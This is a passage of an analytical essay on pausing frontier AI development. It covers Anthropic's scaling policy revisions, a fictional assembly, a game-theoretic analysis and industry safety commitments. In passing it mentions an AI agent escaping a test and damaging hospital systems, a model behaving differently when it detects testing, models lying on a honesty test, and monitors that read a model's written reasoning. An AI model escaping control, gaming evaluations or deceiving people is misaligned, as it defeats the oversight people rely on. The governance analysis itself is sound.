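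A second experiment, with 5,947 simulated discussions, measured how close each final budget came to what a simulated person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences in percentage points. Someone who wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 among four priorities, and got 25 for each, would score 80, because the differences add up to 40. Scores rose when agents were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Among the models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence. In a real consultation, people who wrote shrewder instructions or had a better model could get more of what they wanted.

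The agents also agreed too easily. When the team let them write a policy on swarms of AI agents in their own words, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point the rules allowed. People disagree sharply about a pause, so a process that reached agreement in one round would mislead whoever had to act on the result. Weinberg warns that AI summaries of public comments similarly tend to drop unusual views and exaggerate agreement.

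Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels reject replacing real participation with simulated voices, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Anthis and colleagues partly agree, and recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. Their results give a good reason for caution, because people revised their views more when they joined the discussion than when an agent took their place, and much of the point of an assembly is for its members to learn. A developer also has a conflict of interest if its model is used to report what the public thinks about pausing its work.

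### An assembly on lifting a pause

Suppose one of Larkfield's agents escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers. Parliament in Larkfield's fictional home country bans the company from starting another large training run and orders an assembly of 100 people to set the conditions for lifting the ban. If people volunteer at the Swiss rate, the organisers must send about 20,000 letters to get 500 volunteers for the draw.

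Parliament asks, "What must Larkfield show before it may start another large run, and who must confirm it?" A broader question, such as whether AI should be safe, would produce an answer nobody could apply. Parliament must also decide beforehand what happens if the members can't agree, because deadlock helps Larkfield if the pause then lapses and helps its opponents if the pause continues.

The members read Larkfield's safety case and a dissent from its staff. They question outside evaluators, the hospital's managers, and patients who hope a more capable model will speed up research into their disease. Larkfield says part of its evidence is secret, so the members choose two experts with security clearance to read it and report whether it supports the company's claims.

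After four weekends, 78 members vote to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of escape per test. Statisticians then work out how many tests are needed to check that a model meets this limit. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no escapes in *n* independent tests would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. So 3,000 tests without an escape would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit. One member asks whether the model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. The statisticians can't rule this out, so the assembly also requires Larkfield to prove in unannounced drills that it can shut down every running copy within a minute.

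The assembly can't lift the ban or enforce its conditions. Parliament's law gives that job to a regulator, which must write the conditions into Larkfield's licence within 60 days unless parliament votes to change them. The regulator's own evaluators run the tests, and it can withdraw the licence and fine Larkfield if the company starts early. Since parliament can still overrule the assembly, the arrangement is L2 on the Democracy Levels scale.

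An assembly in the United States could hear the same evidence and reach the same answer, but no regulator could enforce its conditions until Congress gave one power over training runs. Until then, the conditions would go to Larkfield's board, which could reject them and continue.

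## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

A company can also set conditions for its own pauses, without an assembly or a regulator. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It was the first developer to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, and some people who had relied on it accused the company of breaking its word.

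### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level had its own safeguards for storing a model and letting people use it.

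| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe; for example, it only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2 in 2023) | Shows early signs of danger, such as advice on biological weapons that is too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level ability to act autonomously | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat; release only after experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model |
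| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised to define this before training an ASL-3 model | To follow |

Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outran its safeguards. It also set out the procedure:

1. Test a model each time its effective compute grows fourfold, and every three months. (Effective compute is the computing power that the same model would have needed without any improvement in training methods.)
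2. If a test shows signs of the next level and the safeguards are ready, switch them on and continue.
3. If the safeguards are not ready, pause training and check whether the test was too strict.
4. If it was too strict, write better tests, amend the policy and resume.
5. If the model really is close to the next level, keep training paused until the company has defined that level and put its safeguards for storing the model in place.
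6. If the model has already passed the next level, lock down its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic designed the tests to raise the alarm with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the alarm should go off at 10. A model that passed a test at 9.9 units would next be tested at 39.6, which is late but still well short of 60.

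The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Few promises to stop include this, although a developer can't easily stop if it needs revenue from its next model to pay for the chips it is already using.

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company published the change before putting it into effect. The company could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Competition from an ordinary rival would not have counted as an extreme emergency.

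The pledge was unilateral, because Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in support of a British government proposal, described protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

### How Anthropic loosened the policy before 2026

Anthropic made the first major revision in October 2024. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more room to judge when the promise applied. It replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough from danger, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence.

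Some of these changes followed small breaches. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field to give the sixfold margin. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing faults that no outsider could have found, but a regulator would not normally let a company extend its own deadline after missing it.

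Williams and Freund point to a more important change, a footnote in the 2024 version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. The unilateral pledge thus became conditional 16 months before Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions to the policy in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. In May, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who tricked a model into helping them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise not to train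 or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0 and later versions

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. For a model that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

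The company did keep some promises that depend on what its competitors do:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards:** it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and will delay until it can.
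- **If one competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more:** it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Neither promise covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

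In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how the company judges its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success in October 2026, almost three months early.

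Anthropic had published four more versions by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again changed the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

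If AI made research much faster while a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, overall progress would stay constant. Anthropic says it would not count the second condition as met in that case, because the trend might continue. This is a defensible way to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means a developer could rely heavily on AI to build its next model without triggering either promise to delay.

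| | 2023 policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop what | Anthropic can stop its own training and releases | The same |
| What triggers a stop | A model nears the next safety level before its safeguards are ready | A highly capable model, if Anthropic leads or all its leading competitors have strong safeguards; otherwise Anthropic's discretion |
| Who can check | A designated member of staff, the board and the Trust | The same, plus outsiders who review procedure about once a year and risk in certain cases |
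| What follows a breach | Internal reporting; no set penalty | An internal investigation and corrective action; no set penalty |

### The board, the Trust and the stock-market listing

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Because the Trust is only consulted, it could not have blocked version 3.0 directly. It could replace directors who had voted for that version and wait for a new majority to restore the pledge, but that would take a serious conflict with the company. The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

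The Trust has more say over risk assessments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report and to reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. These powers could expose a bad decision, but they do not let the Trust stop a training run.

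Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to offer its shares to the public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* describes the listing as recent in its report on the company's decision to postpone its next model. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains, the company created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out how the three most important classes divide control:

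- Class A, the shares on sale to the public, carries 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters.
- Class F is a single share belonging to a company that the seven founders control. It carries 50.1 per cent of those votes.
- Class T is a single share belonging to the Trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The founders' votes also count towards electing the other directors and deciding on shareholders' proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Without the founders' support, a pension fund could not win a vote to restore Anthropic's pledge, and a hedge fund could not win one to reduce its spending on safety. The listing therefore let the public invest in Anthropic without giving them any control over whether it pauses.

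*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi quoted earlier, concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it resembles a corporate governance body more than an AI safety one. If he is right about the votes, the Trust is a weaker check on the founders than its power to choose most directors suggests.

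Since the listing, any effect of a pause on Anthropic's value would also show in its daily share price. Each founder had between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options. At the $99 a share reported by HuffPost Greece, each holding was worth about $24 billion, so a pause that cut the share price by a tenth would cost each founder about $2.4 billion on paper. Anthropic has warned investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or give up opportunities. The founders have enough votes to make that decision, but they would bear a large part of the cost.

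Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic announced just before its stock market listing that it had activated part of its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic has decided that one of its models is highly capable, the promises that depend on competitors could now apply for the first time.

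### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. The company argued in version 3.0 that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

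In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. The first was that tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models had passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

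The company also said that governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its future safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

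Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at greater length. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the outcome. One of his arguments is that the old policy gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could halt the company's work. He expects more candid reports without that incentive.

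Events shortly before the change give this argument some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. But Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the requirement did not apply.

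Karnofsky also says he never expected to rely mainly on voluntary pauses. He hoped such policies would build agreement on when AI becomes too dangerous, and that governments would then write that agreement into law. In earlier writing, he suggested that these commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful developer was about to pull ahead. Since he now thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely, he would rather have Anthropic publish what it knows about the risks than keep a promise whose main purpose has failed.

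Williams and Freund reply that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law that would let regulators block training.

### Whether the pledge was binding

The angriest criticism concerns what Anthropic's employees told other people. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees said the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some employees said the policy was a firmer promise than anything the company had said about not speeding up AI, and invited the critic to hold Anthropic to it. Other critics say people chose jobs because they believed the company would stop if its models became too dangerous.

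Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision. He regarded the 2023 text as a first version and expected fundamental changes, as in other new projects he had worked on. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who based important decisions on those promises.

Both sides are partly right. Anyone who read the policy in 2023 could see that the board could amend it. But Anthropic had said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, and removing the duty to pause is not incremental. Readers also had no reason to expect Anthropic to drop its promise because of ordinary competition, since the only exception for dangerous rivals was an extreme emergency. The comparison with Ulysses fails because his crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic's board could lift the company's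 commitment whenever it chose.

Employees who called the policy binding may have believed it, but their sincerity can't guarantee a promise that only the board has the power to keep. People outside the company should therefore give more weight to who can change a policy than to how strongly its staff believe in it.

Criticism of the change continued into the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as strict filters on questions about biology and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. These decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety when no rule requires it. But outsiders cannot use them to predict what it will do next time, and the main use of a pledge is to make that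 predictable.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, who stress that they speak for themselves, not GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 but then became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have caused a public scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators. Admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

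They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, however, so they think it lost less than its critics believe. The company kept all its existing safeguards. Its Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, since models can be dangerous before release. No other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The weakness is that Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It must commission an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

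Williams and Freund compare three courses that were open to Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, a footnoted exception for competitors, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted the company to play down the extra risk from its own models. Their preference is reasonable if those were the only choices. But Anthropic could also have kept the duty to pause, moved the exception out of the footnote, and required someone outside the company to confirm that it applied. That would have been just as honest about competition, and Anthropic would have had to prove that competition justified continuing.

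### A game between two developers

A simple game shows why the two sides disagree. Larkfield, the fictional developer, has one rival, Stonebridge, and each must decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented numbers for how much each company values an outcome, with Larkfield's listed first.

| | Stonebridge pauses | Stonebridge continues |
|---|---|---|
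| **Larkfield pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larkfield continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Stonebridge pauses, Larkfield gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Stonebridge continues, Larkfield gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Larkfield is better off continuing in either case, and so is Stonebridge. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

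Now suppose Larkfield unilaterally pledges to pause. Stonebridge gets 3 if it also pauses and 4 if it continues, so it continues. Larkfield then gets 0 if it keeps its pledge and 1 if it breaks it, so the pledge is unstable.

A promise to pause only if the other company does is not enough here either, because once both have agreed, each can gain 1 by continuing in secret. The agreement might hold if the companies faced the same choice repeatedly and could detect cheating, because a company that cheated would gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later round. Cheating would then bring no net gain on average if the chance of another round were always at least one in three. But there may be no later round if the winner of an AI race gains a permanent lead.

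Suppose instead that continuing alone is worth only 2, because the winner would also suffer if its AI escaped control.

| | Stonebridge pauses | Stonebridge continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Larkfield continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Larkfield now does better by pausing if Stonebridge pauses, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does better by continuing if Stonebridge continues. Landemore and Tang compared the AI race to this kind of game, which is called a stag hunt. A conditional pledge can hold because neither company gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping, and neither has to pause alone.

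Each company still needs some confidence that the other will pause. If Larkfield thinks there is a probability *p* that Stonebridge will pause, pausing is worth 3*p* to it on average, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is therefore better only when *p* is above one half. In the first game, continuing is worth 3*p* + 1, so it beats pausing by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

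Anthropic argues against a unilateral pledge on the assumption that a developer that pauses alone gains little or nothing, and that its rivals will continue. The filing for its listing reflects similar reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

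Critics who wanted Anthropic to keep its pledge assume that the payoff for pausing alone is higher than 0. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. If the warning raised that payoff from 0 to 1.5, Larkfield would keep its pledge even while Stonebridge continued, because its payoff for breaking the pledge would be only 1. Anthropic never gave such a warning under the pledge, so nobody knows how governments would react to one.

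People who favour conditional pledges assume that the second game is closer to the truth and that developers can tell what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards depends on the same assumptions, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. The promise also requires strong evidence about every leading competitor. Suppose Larkfield has four such rivals, any one of which could ruin a pause by continuing, and each is independently 80 per cent likely to stop. The chance that all four stop is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Because this is below one half, Larkfield would continue even though it expected each rival, taken individually, to stop.

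## Other promises to stop: OpenAI's charter, the Seoul commitments and the White House accord

A developer that expects its rivals to continue can ask them to join it in a promise, so that no company is put at a disadvantage by being cautious alone. Companies made joint promises to governments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Seoul was the only place where they promised not to build a model at all if it was too dangerous. OpenAI tried a different approach in 2018, when it promised to help a rival instead of racing it.

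### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published its charter in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

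This promise would take OpenAI out of the race but would not pause AI development, because the rival would carry on with OpenAI's help. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, so under a typical agreement an estimate of 49 per cent would free OpenAI from the obligation. There is no public sign that it has ever invoked the clause. OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, Reuters reported, but it did so because of the crisis over Altman's dismissal, not because Anthropic was close to AGI.

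The clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, whereas one of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead. If Anthropic were clearly ahead of OpenAI and both companies kept their word, Anthropic would slow down and OpenAI would help it. But OpenAI would first have to admit that it was behind, and Anthropic would have to admit that its lead was large enough to allow a delay.

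### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

- test models by attacking them, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about dangers with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
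- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study AI's risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change, and help citizens understand it

The companies accepted a general duty to make products safe before release, but they named no test result that would prevent a release or stop a training run. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company just behind the leaders had technically promised nothing about its next model. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

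Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the security of model weights, for example, they looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. They searched documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

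The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, or four points. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which can't be right, since none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three points.) The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4 per cent. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

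These scores partly reflect how much each company disclosed, because a company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security. High scores are also hard to interpret. Every company published its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produced either.

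### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

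This promise covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for competition. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models cross them. If one company tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and another tolerates 1 in 10, both can keep the promise while running very different risks. Companies can also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or dangerous to share.

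Many signatories have published frameworks, but there is much less evidence about whether they follow them. The fullest account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Its findings, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, summarises, include three disputed cases:

- **xAI** published only a draft by the deadline, with many placeholders, and a fuller framework six months late. The framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a model for coding.
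- **OpenAI** classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for that ability.
- **Google** released an update to its Deep Think system that more than doubled a predecessor's score on a reasoning test. It first relied on the older model's safety evaluations, then said it had done more without publishing them.

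All three companies released their models. xAI's case is the clearest, because its framework set a numerical limit and the coding model exceeded it. The other two cases depend on what the company meant by its own words, and as Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

Companies have also written exceptions for competition into the frameworks required by the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only after confirming that the danger had changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google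 DeepMind was less specific, writing in its February 2025 framework that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but a series of companies could meet them while the danger grew. If one careless release raised the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1 to 5 per cent, and six other companies' later releases each added half a point, the chance would reach 8 per cent. Each of those six companies could still call its own contribution small.

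### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company must:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems
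2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
4. appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

Nothing in these layers requires a company to stop. A company that discovers a problem must fix it but can continue training in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super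 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and publicly verifiable. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside assessment, but it mostly does not follow this advice. It gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same four duties as OpenAI. Nvidia could do far more to stop a dangerous training run by refusing to supply the developer with chips, but the four layers do not include this.

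| | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop what | OpenAI could stop competing with a rival | No promise to stop | Each company could abandon its own model | No promise to stop |
| What triggers a stop | A careful rival comes close to AGI | Nothing | The company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Nothing |
| Who could check | No outsider | Anyone, from what companies publish | Anyone, from what companies publish | An outside auditor, working with the company |
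| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and wrote that it might make sense to put the four layers into law over time. The meetings could matter more than the layers, because competitors could use them to discuss a common limit.

### Proposals for common limits

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that those standards be based partly on perplexity.

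A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, by giving every possible token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a two-token text. Their product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that assigns a probability of 1/2 to both tokens has a perplexity of 2.

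OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning, a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39 and 2 becomes 0.69. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which new abilities appeared. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

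The halt he proposes would begin when a model reached an agreed perplexity score. One possible milestone for lifting it is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such a limit is easier to apply than tests for particular dangers, because developers can track perplexity during pretraining and stop at the agreed number. It could also remain useful for longer than a compute threshold. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

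Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- **Comparison:** developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data.
- **Relevance:** perplexity does not measure any task that people care about.
- **Later training:** step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- **Unknown minimum:** nobody knows the lowest possible score. Close to it, a small improvement may bring a large gain in ability.

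The third weakness is the most serious for a limit on development, because a developer could stop pretraining at the agreed score and keep making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover that stage too.

The first weakness could also make a limit easy to evade. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. OpenAI is unlikely to give that code to competitors. If each company chose its own text, a company that wanted to keep training could pick text that is hard to predict, making its model appear less capable than it was. An independent body could hold a shared secret text and run the test, but Pachocki does not name one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief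 scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he also set no first limit or starting date.

Eight days later Altman and Brockman published a broader proposal, the essay on keeping people in control. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make that commitment.

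Perplexity is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than humans, so by this measure AI passed people years ago. A limit set relative to people would need a comparison of what humans and models can do or understand, and the essay doesn't provide one.

The essay also does not specify what the first limit would be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The developers would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei, writing the same day, wanted the law to set them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called his proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

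### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

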